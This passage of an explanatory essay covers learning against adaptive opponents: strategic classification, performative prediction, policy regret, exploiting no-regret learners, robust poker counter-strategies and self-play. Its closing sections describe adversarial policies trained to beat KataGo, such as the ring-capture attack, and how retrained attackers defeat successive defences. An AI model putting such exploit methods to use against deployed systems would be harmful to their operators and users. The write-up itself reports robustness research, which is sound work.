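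Fresh data is also a more reliable remedy for a bad proxy than for a fading edge. Gao and colleagues considered dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* stages and training a new reward model on new human ratings before each one. If α and β stayed the same, the final gold score would rise in proportion to the logarithm of *k*. That assumption is easier to accept when the raters are not trying to defeat the chatbot. When a fund retrains on last month's trades, its rivals may have retrained too, and they can then learn from its new behaviour.

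## Learning while others respond to the learner

A fund that retrains on last month's trades learns from data that its own trading helped to produce. Ordinary statistical learning theory helps it little, because it assumes that new data will come from the same source as the old, whatever the learner does with its predictions. Theories that drop this assumption differ in how they model the responses of others. Some model people who respond to a published rule, or whose behaviour shifts with the learner's predictions. Others model an opponent who remembers what the learner did, or who works out how the learner learns and plans around it.

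### Publishing a rule that people can game

The number of books in a child's home predicts how well the child will do at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could get their children in by buying books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between two players. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Before the Jury applies the rule, the Contestant sees it and changes his features if acceptance is worth more to him than the money or effort needed to secure it. The Jury wants to decide correctly about the person as he was before the change.

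Suppose a lender approves anyone with a credit score of 600 or more. Approval is worth 1,000 to an applicant, and each extra point costs 25 to gain through tricks that don't improve the applicant's ability to repay. Buying up to 40 points is therefore worthwhile, so applicants with genuine scores as low as 560 can get approved. The lender can restore its original selection, and keep its edge in picking good borrowers, by raising the cutoff to 640, which only applicants with genuine scores of 600 or more can afford to reach. But applicants with genuine scores between 600 and 639 now have to buy points they didn't need before. If their scores are evenly spread, they pay about 500 on average, half of what approval is worth to them.

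The lender's problem is easy because its applicants' costs have a simple form, which Hardt and colleagues call separable:

cost(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

Here *x* is the Contestant's true position and *y* is the one he presents. In the example, both functions are 25 times the score. With separable costs, everyone who games the rule can aim for the accepted position with the lowest cost, so the cost of that position alone determines who is accepted. The Jury can therefore replace any complicated rule with a single cut-off and accept the same people. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that learns a nearly optimal cut-off from labelled examples.

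For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even a locally optimal rule can be hard to find. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls separable costs a "strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement". The lender's applicants could easily fail to meet it. If some of them can buy points at 10 each, they can gain 100 points, and a line at 640 admits them from 540 upwards. A line at 700 would keep out those with genuine scores below 600, but it would also shut out everyone else with a genuine score below 660.

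The lender also has to know the costs. If a point costs 20, a line at 640 admits applicants from 590, but if it costs 50, the same line rejects genuine applicants below 620. Hardt and colleagues tested the effect of such errors using spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated what it would cost spammers to change their messages, then let the amount of gaming differ from what their model predicted. Their method still classified more accurately than a standard one, even when there was little gaming. The reviews were real but the gaming was modelled, so the test is better evidence that the method tolerates wrong cost estimates than that it works against actual spammers. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) does not assume that the learner knows the costs. Instead, the learner publishes a series of rules and learns from how people respond to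 each.

A trading program that buys when the order queue shows enough demand is in much the same position as the lender, and a spoofer is like an applicant buying points. If the program raises its threshold, spoofers need larger fake orders, which are riskier to post. But genuine buyers have no reason to inflate their orders, since they don't want the program to bid against them. The program will therefore miss some real demand and lose part of its edge, even if the spoofing stops.

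### Retraining on data that the model has changed

A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome. They write D(θ) for the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use. Strategic classification is a special case, in which D(θ) includes the applicants' efforts to game the rule.

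A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. It is performatively optimal if it does at least as well on the data it produces as any other model would do on the data that other model would produce. Only performative optimality accounts for the reaction each alternative would cause.

The informed trader from Kyle's model can show how retraining works. Suppose that every month some share is underpriced by 10. A fund predicts its edge per share from what it earned the month before, and buys 100 shares for each point of predicted edge. Each share it buys raises the price by 0.005, so

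edge = 10 − c × (last prediction), with c = 100 × 0.005 = 0.5

Before the fund starts trading, its prediction is in effect 0 and the edge in the data is 10 per share. The fund therefore predicts 10, buys 1,000 shares and earns 5 on each. It then predicts 5, buys 500 shares and earns 7.5 on each. Its later predictions are 7.5, 6.25 and so on, approaching a stable point of about 6.67, where the fund earns what it predicts.

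If the price reacts three times as strongly, *c* is 1.5 and the predictions run 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25. In the second month, the fund sells short a share it should buy. A stable point still exists, at 4, but each retraining moves the prediction further from it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The number ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The loss function scores the model's errors; γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. For squared errors, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the fund's *c*, so the condition is that *c* is below 1. Each retraining then multiplies the remaining error by at most *c*.

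Crowding could plausibly produce one of their counterexamples. Suppose rivals all enter a trade at once when its predicted profit reaches 0.5, and the actual profit is 0 if they enter and 1 if they do not. If a model predicts 1, rivals enter, so it retrains to predict 0. Rivals then stay out, so it retrains to predict 1. The model alternates between the two predictions forever because there is no stable point.

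Even a stable point may not be the most profitable one. At its stable prediction of 6.67, the fund buys 667 shares and makes about 4,440. If it bought 1,000, as Kyle's trader does, it would earn only 5 a share but 5,000 in total. The retraining fund never discovers this because it treats each month's edge as independent of its own orders, which partly determine it.

A stable model may not even be the most accurate one. Suppose, adapting a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, that 70 per cent of a risky group default if the bank rates their chance of default at 50 per cent, and that every ten points added to the rating adds two points to the default rate. The stable rating is 75 per cent, at which exactly 75 per cent default. But a rating of 83 per cent has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), although only 77 per cent default, because the higher rating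 causes more defaults and so makes the outcome less uncertain. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data react weakly to the model and the loss is strongly curved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart in general, and they give conditions under which a learner can search for the optimal model directly.

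The convergence theorem covers one predictor, but the fund's arithmetic extends to several. Each fund's predictions would converge if it traded alone. Suppose two funds have the same signal, trade by the same rule and retrain every month. Together they move the price twice as far, so *c* is in effect 1, and their predictions alternate between 10 and 0. A third such fund raises *c* to 1.5, and the predictions diverge.

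More cautious retraining helps if all three funds do it. If each fund moves its prediction only a fifth of the way towards last month's edge, the predictions go 2, 3, 3.5 and settle at 4. But if only one fund is cautious, the swings continue to grow. So crowding can reduce an edge and make what remains harder to measure, and a single fund cannot always fix that by changing how it learns.

### What another policy would have provoked

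A learner that acts repeatedly can measure its performance by regret, the difference between what the best fixed choice in hindsight would have earned and what the learner earned. The usual calculation assumes, as a backtest does, that the opponent would have made the same moves against that fixed choice. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the learner's actual choices while the learner makes different ones. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's earnings with what a fixed choice would have earned if the opponent had reacted to that choice from the start.

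The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

Over 100 rounds, a learner that always defects earns 5 once and 1 in each of the other 99 rounds, for a total of 104. Against the opponent's actual moves, always cooperating would have earned only 3, so the learner has no ordinary regret. But if the learner had cooperated throughout, the opponent would have too, and the learner would have earned 300.

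| Learner's policy | Earnings | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The cooperator has an ordinary regret of 200 because defecting against 100 recorded acts of cooperation would have earned 500. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also concludes that ordinary regret has no natural meaning against an opponent who adapts. Arora and colleagues note that a learner can even reduce its ordinary regret by making the alternatives look worse, for example by provoking a punishment that would lower the payoff of every choice equally.

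No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that punishes one particular opening move. If the learner opens with that move, it loses 1 in every later round, and otherwise it loses nothing. With two possible moves, the learner must open with one of them at least half the time, and the opponent can choose to punish that one. The learner cannot undo its opening once it discovers the rule. Its ordinary regret is zero, because nothing it does after the opening changes its losses.

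A learner can do better when its opponent remembers only a limited number of recent rounds. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each chosen action for a block of rounds and judge it by its average payoff. Against tit-for-tat, in blocks of ten, defecting averages at most 1.4, because only the first round of a block can earn 5. Cooperating averages at least 2.7. The learner can now see that cooperation pays more, which single-round payoffs would have hidden. But it updates only once per block. For a standard trial-and-error learner, the guaranteed limit on total regret therefore grows roughly with T^(2/3) instead of √T, where *T* is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, the limit over a million rounds is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

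### Luring a learner that trusts its past

Tit-for-tat reacts by a simple rule and isn't trying to exploit anyone. An opponent that knows how the learner learns can do much more. Many learning rules have a guarantee called no-regret, which means that ordinary regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the best-known one, exponential weights. It picks each action at random with a probability proportional to

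(1 + η)^(total payoff of the action so far / h)

where *h* is the largest possible payoff and η sets how fast it learns. With *k* actions and *n* rounds, the right η keeps regret per round below 2h√(ln k / n). The randomness is essential, because an opponent who could predict the next action exactly could make that action worthless every time.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows that others can exploit no-regret learners that use exponential weights or several other popular rules. These rules are mean-based, which means they almost never choose an action whose total past payoff is well behind the best. As a result, they keep choosing an action that used to do well after it stops doing well.

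Suppose a seller offers a single buyer one item in each of 1,200 rounds. In each round, the item is worth 25 to the buyer with probability 1/2, 50 with probability 1/4, and 100 with probability 1/4. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 25 a round, or 30,000 in total. Suppose the seller instead gives the item away whenever the buyer bids high in the first 600 rounds, then charges 100 for each high bid in the remaining 600.

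The buyer keeps a separate running total for each value of the item. When the item is worth 25, bidding high gains 25 in each free round and loses 75 in each expensive one, so the buyer bids high until round 800, when the losses have cancelled the gains. When it is worth 50, the losses cancel the gains only at the end of the game. When it is worth 100, the buyer never has a reason to stop. On average, the seller earns 20,000 between rounds 601 and 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 20,000 afterwards, when the buyer buys half the time. This total of 40,000 is a third more than the best fixed price would earn, yet the buyer has no regret, because no single bid would have done better over the whole game.

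With more bidding options, the seller can take nearly the entire value of the items, which is 60,000 here, without knowing how often each value occurs. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends this to auctions with several mean-based buyers. The scheme depends on luring buyers into bidding more than the item is worth to them. If the buyer never does that, the seller can still earn 35,000 in this example by starting with a high minimum price and lowering it over time.

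Braverman and colleagues cite a study of advertisers on the search engine Bing by Nekipelov and colleagues, in which most advertisers' bids were consistent with no-regret learning. This finding makes the danger plausible, but many rules could produce such bids, including rules that are not mean-based, and the finding is not evidence that Bing exploited anyone.

Braverman and colleagues also offer the buyer a defence. When the item is worth 50, the buyer would do better to behave as it does when the item is worth 25 and stop at round 800. Their defence is a learning rule that also has no regret about such alternatives, and they prove that a seller facing it can't do better in the long run than by charging the best fixed price.

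### The most an opponent can gain

The best fixed price is an example of a Stackelberg value. This is the most an opponent could earn per round by committing to a strategy first, if the learner then played its best response. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove, under mild assumptions, that an opponent can get at least about this much from any no-regret learner in a long game. The opponent only has to keep playing the strategy it would have committed to while the learner adjusts. They also study when the opponent can get more.

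The table shows a game based on one of theirs. In each cell, the opponent's payoff comes first and the learner's second.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the opponent commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages 0 at best, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

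Suppose the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. For simplicity, assume the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far, which mean-based rules come close to doing in long games. It plays Left during the first half. When the opponent switches, Left's small lead disappears within a few rounds. Right's total is 0, and Middle's starts at −500 and rises by only 1 a round, so the learner plays Right almost to the end. The opponent earns nearly 1,000, whereas commitment would have earned it nothing.

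The learner's ordinary regret is close to zero, since Middle and Right would each have earned 0 over the whole game. The mistake shows up in its swap regret, which is the total, over all actions, of how much more the best single substitute would have earned in the rounds where the learner played that action. The learner played Right in almost 500 rounds, and Middle would have earned 1 in each of them, so its swap regret is almost 500.

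Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a no-swap-regret learner, meaning one whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero. The proof groups the rounds by the action the learner played. If the learner has almost no swap regret, each action must have been close to a best response to the opponent's average play in those rounds. The opponent could therefore have committed to that average play and received the same response, so it cannot have earned more than the Stackelberg value in those rounds. This limit applies to every group of rounds, so it also applies to the opponent's average over the whole game.

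Low swap regret is also necessary in some games. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) constructs one in which an opponent can earn more than its Stackelberg value against any learner without low swap regret. Ordinary no-regret learning is enough to prevent this if the learner has only two actions or the game is zero-sum.

Rock-paper-scissors is a game of the second kind. After winning 250 from the opponent who favoured rock, the program that always played paper lost it all once she switched to scissors. A learner that plays the move with the highest total would switch from paper to rock after 125 rounds of scissors and keep half of its winnings. It would still need to randomise, or she could learn to predict its switches. If it did, she could not make it lose on average over a long match.

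The cap on an opponent's gain doesn't ensure that the learner does well. A seller can still charge its best fixed price, and a learner that always defects against tit-for-tat has no swap regret, although it earns about a third of what it would by cooperating. In simulations of the same kind of cooperation game, *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026) found that both exponential weights and no-swap-regret learners settled on defection. It also found that the extra protection could be a disadvantage, because in a game with more than one equilibrium, exponential weights tended to steer a no-swap-regret learner towards the equilibrium where exponential weights had the higher payoff.

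A learner that resists manipulation may also be easier for an opponent to figure out. An opponent who does not know the learner's payoffs has to find the best strategy to commit to by trial and error. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based learner, but much more slowly against a no-swap-regret learner.

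### Newer rules that resist manipulation

Recent research has reduced the computation these protections require for one learner and shown how much they can require for several. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) deals with learners whose choices vary continuously, such as how to divide money between *d* assets. It gives a simpler efficient algorithm for minimising one version of swap regret, with total regret over *T* rounds growing in proportion to *d*√*T*. The algorithm also minimises a related quantity, profile swap regret, which guarantees that an opponent gains nothing in the long run by changing strategy over time.

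*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers several learners facing one opponent, such as sellers who use pricing programs on a marketplace and the marketplace's owner. The owner has far more data than any seller and can design the rules to take as much of the sellers' profit as possible. If the sellers could share secret random numbers, they could act as one learner, and the two-player result would protect them. But competitors may not trust one another, and regulators often restrict what they can share. Collina and colleagues prove that when the sellers randomise separately, the owner may be able to manipulate them as a group even if each has no swap regret.

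They also construct a set of learning rules that prevents this. In every round, the sellers use the shared history of the owner's actions to set up an artificial game, compute an equilibrium of it, and each play their own part. After *T* rounds, the average play is within √(2/T) of a set of outcomes from which the owner gains nothing by changing strategy over time. That is a distance of 0.01 after 20,000 rounds. (Their full construction adds a further step to ensure that the owner can reach each of those outcomes with a fixed strategy.)

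Collina and colleagues' design requires computing an equilibrium in every round, which no known method can do efficiently in all games. They prove that any efficient set of rules with the same guarantees would also give an efficient way to compute approximate equilibria in general, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Particular markets may have enough structure to make the problem easier, as earlier work on single-item auctions suggests.

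The opponent does not always benefit from facing several learners, though. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the opponent earns less than its Stackelberg value.

### Which assumptions fail in real markets

Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. Lopez-Lira and Tang's headline strategy may be a counterexample, because its Sharpe ratio fell although the underlying model stayed the same. If improving rivals caused part of that fall, the stable point would have moved while a fund retrained on its own results, and a convergence theorem that assumes a fixed reaction would be little help in predicting where the fund's model would end up.

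The assumption of limited memory is just as doubtful. It may hold for a market maker whose program responds only to the last few minutes of trading, but a rival that has worked out a fund's trading rule will not forget it after a few quiet weeks, and neither will the readers of a published paper. Revealing the rule to them is closer to the case where an opponent punishes the learner's opening move forever.

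The theory of manipulation usually assumes that one opponent controls what the learner faces. That is a fair assumption for a search engine that sells advertising or a marketplace that sets its own fees. In a share market, a trader who wanted to lure a program by selling too cheaply for a while would have to sell to everyone, and other buyers would take most of the underpriced shares. This should make long schemes like the free items expensive, though a brief one such as momentum ignition can still work. The defence is also harder in share markets, because the learners in Collina and colleagues' construction have to know one another's payoffs, which competing funds guard closely.

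The guarantees also need many rounds to become useful. Suppose a fund uses exponential weights to choose among ten strategies each month, and monthly returns can vary over a range of 10 percentage points. After ten years, the bound allows an average shortfall of about 2.8 points a month against the best of the ten. The average strategy in McLean and Pontiff's study earned only 0.58 per cent a month before it decayed. The bound describes the worst case, and the real shortfall would probably be much smaller. But the fund would need about 92,000 months to reduce the guaranteed limit to a tenth of a point, while a program that makes a decision every second would complete that many rounds in four trading days. On this count, the theory suits high-speed trading and online advertising much better than a fund that rebalances monthly.

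## Training a policy that is hard to exploit

Learning rules with low swap regret limit what an opponent can gain over a long match, but a learner can lose a lot before that limit takes effect. A designer can limit losses from the first round by choosing a policy that no opponent can beat by more than a set amount on average. Such a policy earns less from opponents who make mistakes, so the designer has to decide how much profit to give up.

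### The gain-and-exposure frontier

Against the rock-paper-scissors opponent who favours rock, always playing paper earns 0.25 a round but can lose 1 a round if she switches to scissors. Playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third earns 0.167 a round, two-thirds as much, and can lose at most 0.333, one-third as much.

To find the best policy at any level of exposure, let *r*, *p* and *s* be the player's shares of rock, paper and scissors. Against the biased opponent, paper earns 0.25, scissors loses 0.25 and rock breaks even, so

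gain = 0.25(p − s)

An opponent trying to exploit the player can earn *r* − *s* by always playing paper, *p* − *r* by always playing scissors, or *s* − *p* by always playing rock. Exploitability is the largest of these. If it must not exceed *e*, then *p* − *r* and *r* − *s* are each at most *e*. Their sum, *p* − *s*, is then at most 2*e*, so the gain is at most *e*/2.

The player reaches this limit by starting from equal thirds and moving a share *e* from scissors to paper. Beyond *e* = 1/3 she has no scissors left, so she has to replace rock with paper, and the best possible gain is (1 + *e*)/8. The last column of the table shows a cruder policy, in which she tosses a weighted coin each round to choose between equilibrium play and paper.

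| Exploitability | Best possible gain | Gain from the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The middle column shows the frontier between gain and exposure. The frontier rises four times as fast at first as it does later, so a cautious player gives up less gain than one might expect. The coin toss does worse because it still sometimes plays scissors, which loses to the opponent's favourite move and should be dropped first.

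### Restricted Nash response

Poker has far too many possible policies for anyone to trace the frontier this way. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a method that works in large games. The player assumes that the opponent will follow a known habit with probability *q*, and will otherwise do whatever hurts her most. She then picks the policy with the highest value of

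q × gain − (1 − q) × exploitability

This is a restricted Nash response. In the rock-paper-scissors example, each extra unit of exposure adds half a unit of gain until exposure reaches 1/3, and an eighth of a unit after that. If *q* is the player's confidence that her opponent has the habit, exposure up to 1/3 is worthwhile when *q*/2 is more than 1 − *q*, which means *q* above 2/3. Going further is worthwhile only when *q* is above 8/9. A player who is less than two-thirds sure of the habit should therefore play the equilibrium. Between two-thirds and eight-ninths she should play one-third rock and two-thirds paper, and above eight-ninths she should always play paper.

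Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted Nash response always lies on the frontier. If another policy earned more from the habit and were no more exploitable, it would score higher on the formula, and the player would have picked it. The formula also limits her exposure, because equilibrium play scores at least 0 and the chosen policy must therefore do so too. Its exploitability is then at most *q*/(1 − *q*) times its gain. At *q* = 0.5, she never risks more than she expects to win from the habit.

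*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) measured this in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, using a version of the method that looks only a limited number of moves ahead. At *q* = 0.5, exploitability was usually less than a tenth of the gain. Against near-optimal opponents, exploitability could exceed the gain, because limited look-ahead weakens the guarantee.

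To compute the response, a designer adds a coin toss to the start of the game. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* explains that only the opponent sees the outcome, which decides whether she must follow the model of her habit or can play freely. An ordinary equilibrium solver can then solve the modified game.

Johanson and colleagues tried the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em. They built counter-strategies to seven poker programs and played each counter-strategy against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale. For the restricted responses, they chose *q* to keep exploitability near 100. The table gives results for three of the targets.

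| Target program | Best response, against target | Best response, average of all eight | Restricted response, against target | Restricted response, average of all eight | Near-equilibrium, against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 | 123 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |

The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 across all eight. A restricted response therefore sacrificed little performance when it faced an opponent other than the intended one, while a plain best response usually lost.

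Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long the solver had run, much like an opponent before and after a small correction. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, about 30 per cent less than the 106 won by the best response to S1239. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, compared with 111 for the restricted response to S1239. A designer who expects the opponent to fix part of a mistake has good reason to prefer the restricted version, because it concentrates on weaknesses that survive small changes.

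The method needs a good model of the habit, which can take a lot of data. Johanson and colleagues typically watched each program for 5 million hands. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) adds that the response can overfit the model. Johanson and Bowling address both problems in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* by letting *q* differ from one decision to the next, so a player can trust the model less in situations she has seldom seen.

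### Checking a policy before playing it

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a program whose safety does not depend on its model of the opponent being right. The program counts how often the opponent takes each kind of action and compares this with equilibrium play. It treats a difference as a habit only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the chance of any false alarm during a match below 5 per cent. It then computes restricted responses at several values of *q*. Before playing a response, it calculates exactly how much a best-responding opponent could win against it, and discards the response if that amount exceeds a budget. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's profit but cannot push its expected loss over the budget.

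Against one Leduc opponent whose mistakes were small and spread over many decisions, a response at *q* = 0.5 captured 46 per cent of the best response's gain with 6 per cent of the best response's exploitability. A version that used the same model but chose between the equilibrium and the best response by coin toss was exploitable for 2.04 chips a hand, compared with 0.15 for Li and Huang's method. The coin toss has the same weakness in rock-paper-scissors, on a smaller scale.

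Li and Huang's program stayed within its budget in all 36,000 hands they audited, across three small games. But the exact calculation requires searching the whole game, which is possible only in small games. In a larger version of Leduc, the program often failed to confirm any habit during a short match, so it played safely and earned little.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A limit on losses per round can still allow a large total loss. A player who can lose 0.333 a round could lose 333 over 1,000 rounds to an opponent who works out her policy at the start. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studies a stricter standard, under which a player must expect to earn at least the value of the game over the whole match against any opponent.

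A player can meet this requirement by tracking her expected winnings above the value of the game and never risking more than that balance. The balance starts at 0, so she begins with equilibrium play. In rock-paper-scissors she can never do anything else, because equilibrium play earns 0 on average against every opponent and the balance stays at 0. Even if her opponent plays rock a thousand times in a row, she can't safely exploit it.

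The opponent has to make a mistake that lowers her expected payoff even against equilibrium play, as when a poker player folds a hand that cannot lose. Suppose she forfeits a round, which gives the player 1 whatever the player does. The balance is now 1, enough to risk playing paper with certainty in the next round. If the opponent throws rock, the balance rises to 2. If she throws scissors, it falls to 0, and the player returns to the equilibrium having lost nothing overall.

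The account has to record expected winnings, because actual winnings include luck. A player at equilibrium wins a third of her rounds and loses a third by chance. If she risks the lucky wins but cannot recover the unlucky losses, she can fall below the value of the game on average.

The method also needs an exact equilibrium, which no one has yet computed for large poker games. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the player's approximate strategy, which gives a weaker but usable guarantee. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a similar floor even to strategies a player tries solely to learn about an opponent.

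### Training against copies and against populations

Nobody can compute an equilibrium for Go or for a share market, so these methods do not apply to them directly. Developers of game-playing programs usually rely on self-play, in which a program plays copies of itself and learns from the results. Learning to beat the latest copy can lead a program back to the strategy it started with. For example, a program that plays rock learns to beat itself with paper, then beats paper with scissors and scissors with rock. The program also practices only in positions that it and its copies tend to create, so self-play will not reveal that it misjudges an unusual arrangement of stones if neither side ever sets it up.

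Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, addresses the circling by having the program respond to the average of all its past play. If it starts with rock and switches to the new move whenever two moves tie for best, it then plays paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times and paper again. After these ten moves, its record contains four rocks, three papers and three scissors, and the best reply to that mixture earns only 0.1 per game. After 100 moves, the best reply earns 0.01. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average approaches an equilibrium. A designer has to use the average, however, because the latest move on its own is still predictable.

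Large games have too many situations to average move by move. Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced in 2017, work with a list of whole policies instead:

1. Play every policy on the list against every other and record the results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game and compute its equilibrium, which is a mixture of the listed policies.
3. Train a new policy to beat that mixture.
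4. Add the new policy to the list and start again, stopping when training finds nothing that beats the mixture.

If the list contains only rock, the first new policy is paper. Paper beats rock, so the mixture is then all paper, and the next new policy is scissors. With all three on the list, the mixture is a third of each, nothing beats it, and the process stops. Plain self-play would have returned to rock and repeated the cycle. In a large game, training only approximates the best reply, so the process can stop even though a winning reply exists.

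League training puts more effort into finding those replies. Vinyals and colleagues used it in 2019 for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. The main agents play one another and frozen earlier versions, and play more often against the ones that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, train to beat the current main agents and need not be good at anything else. A third group trains to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. The developers regularly add frozen copies of all these agents to the league so that the main agents don't lose the ability to beat old strategies. They also restart the exploiters from time to time to find new weaknesses.

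### Beating KataGo without playing well

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and can capture a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it. KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat KataGo.

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo frozen during training, so the attacker's opponent never adapted. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started from random play, so Wang and colleagues first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version each time it won often enough.

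The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, it won 99.9 per cent of games, but only when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues added a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

A new attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won over 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes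 over an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who would easily beat the attacker, so the three form a loop. This is a clear counterexample to a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, that such loops become rarer in real games as players improve, which would have made self-play safer for the strongest programs. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the attacker's strategy from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a KataGo program online, without a computer's help.

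This is counter-exploitation, and the attacker's edge could also decay. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. The retrained attacker won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

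### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether three more thorough defences would withstand new attackers trained against each one.

The first defence was KataGo's own training on known attack positions, which had continued for more than another year. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but after the attacker was trained further against it, the attacker won 92 per cent of games. That training took 8 per cent as much computation as the defence. Another attacker learned a new trick, in which KataGo gives up two stones without accounting for the rule that forbids it to recapture. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from two of the new attackers. One attacker's win rate fell from 65 to 3 per cent, and the other's from 91 per cent to 0. Tseng and colleagues then trained yet another ring attacker,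 which won most of its games against the latest version.

The second defence was nine rounds of iterated adversarial training. In each round, the defender trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved defender. The defender played 18 per cent of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. The final defender could beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that had not played the earlier defenders, and it won 81 per cent of games against the final defender with less than 5 per cent of the defender's training compute.

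The third defence tested whether KataGo's type of neural network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and its developer suspected that this made large rings hard to evaluate. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached roughly the level of top professionals, but a retrained ring attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games.

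The table gives the attackers' results. Training cost includes the earlier attacker that each one started from.

| Defence | Attacker | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost, as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
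| Known positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | New ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
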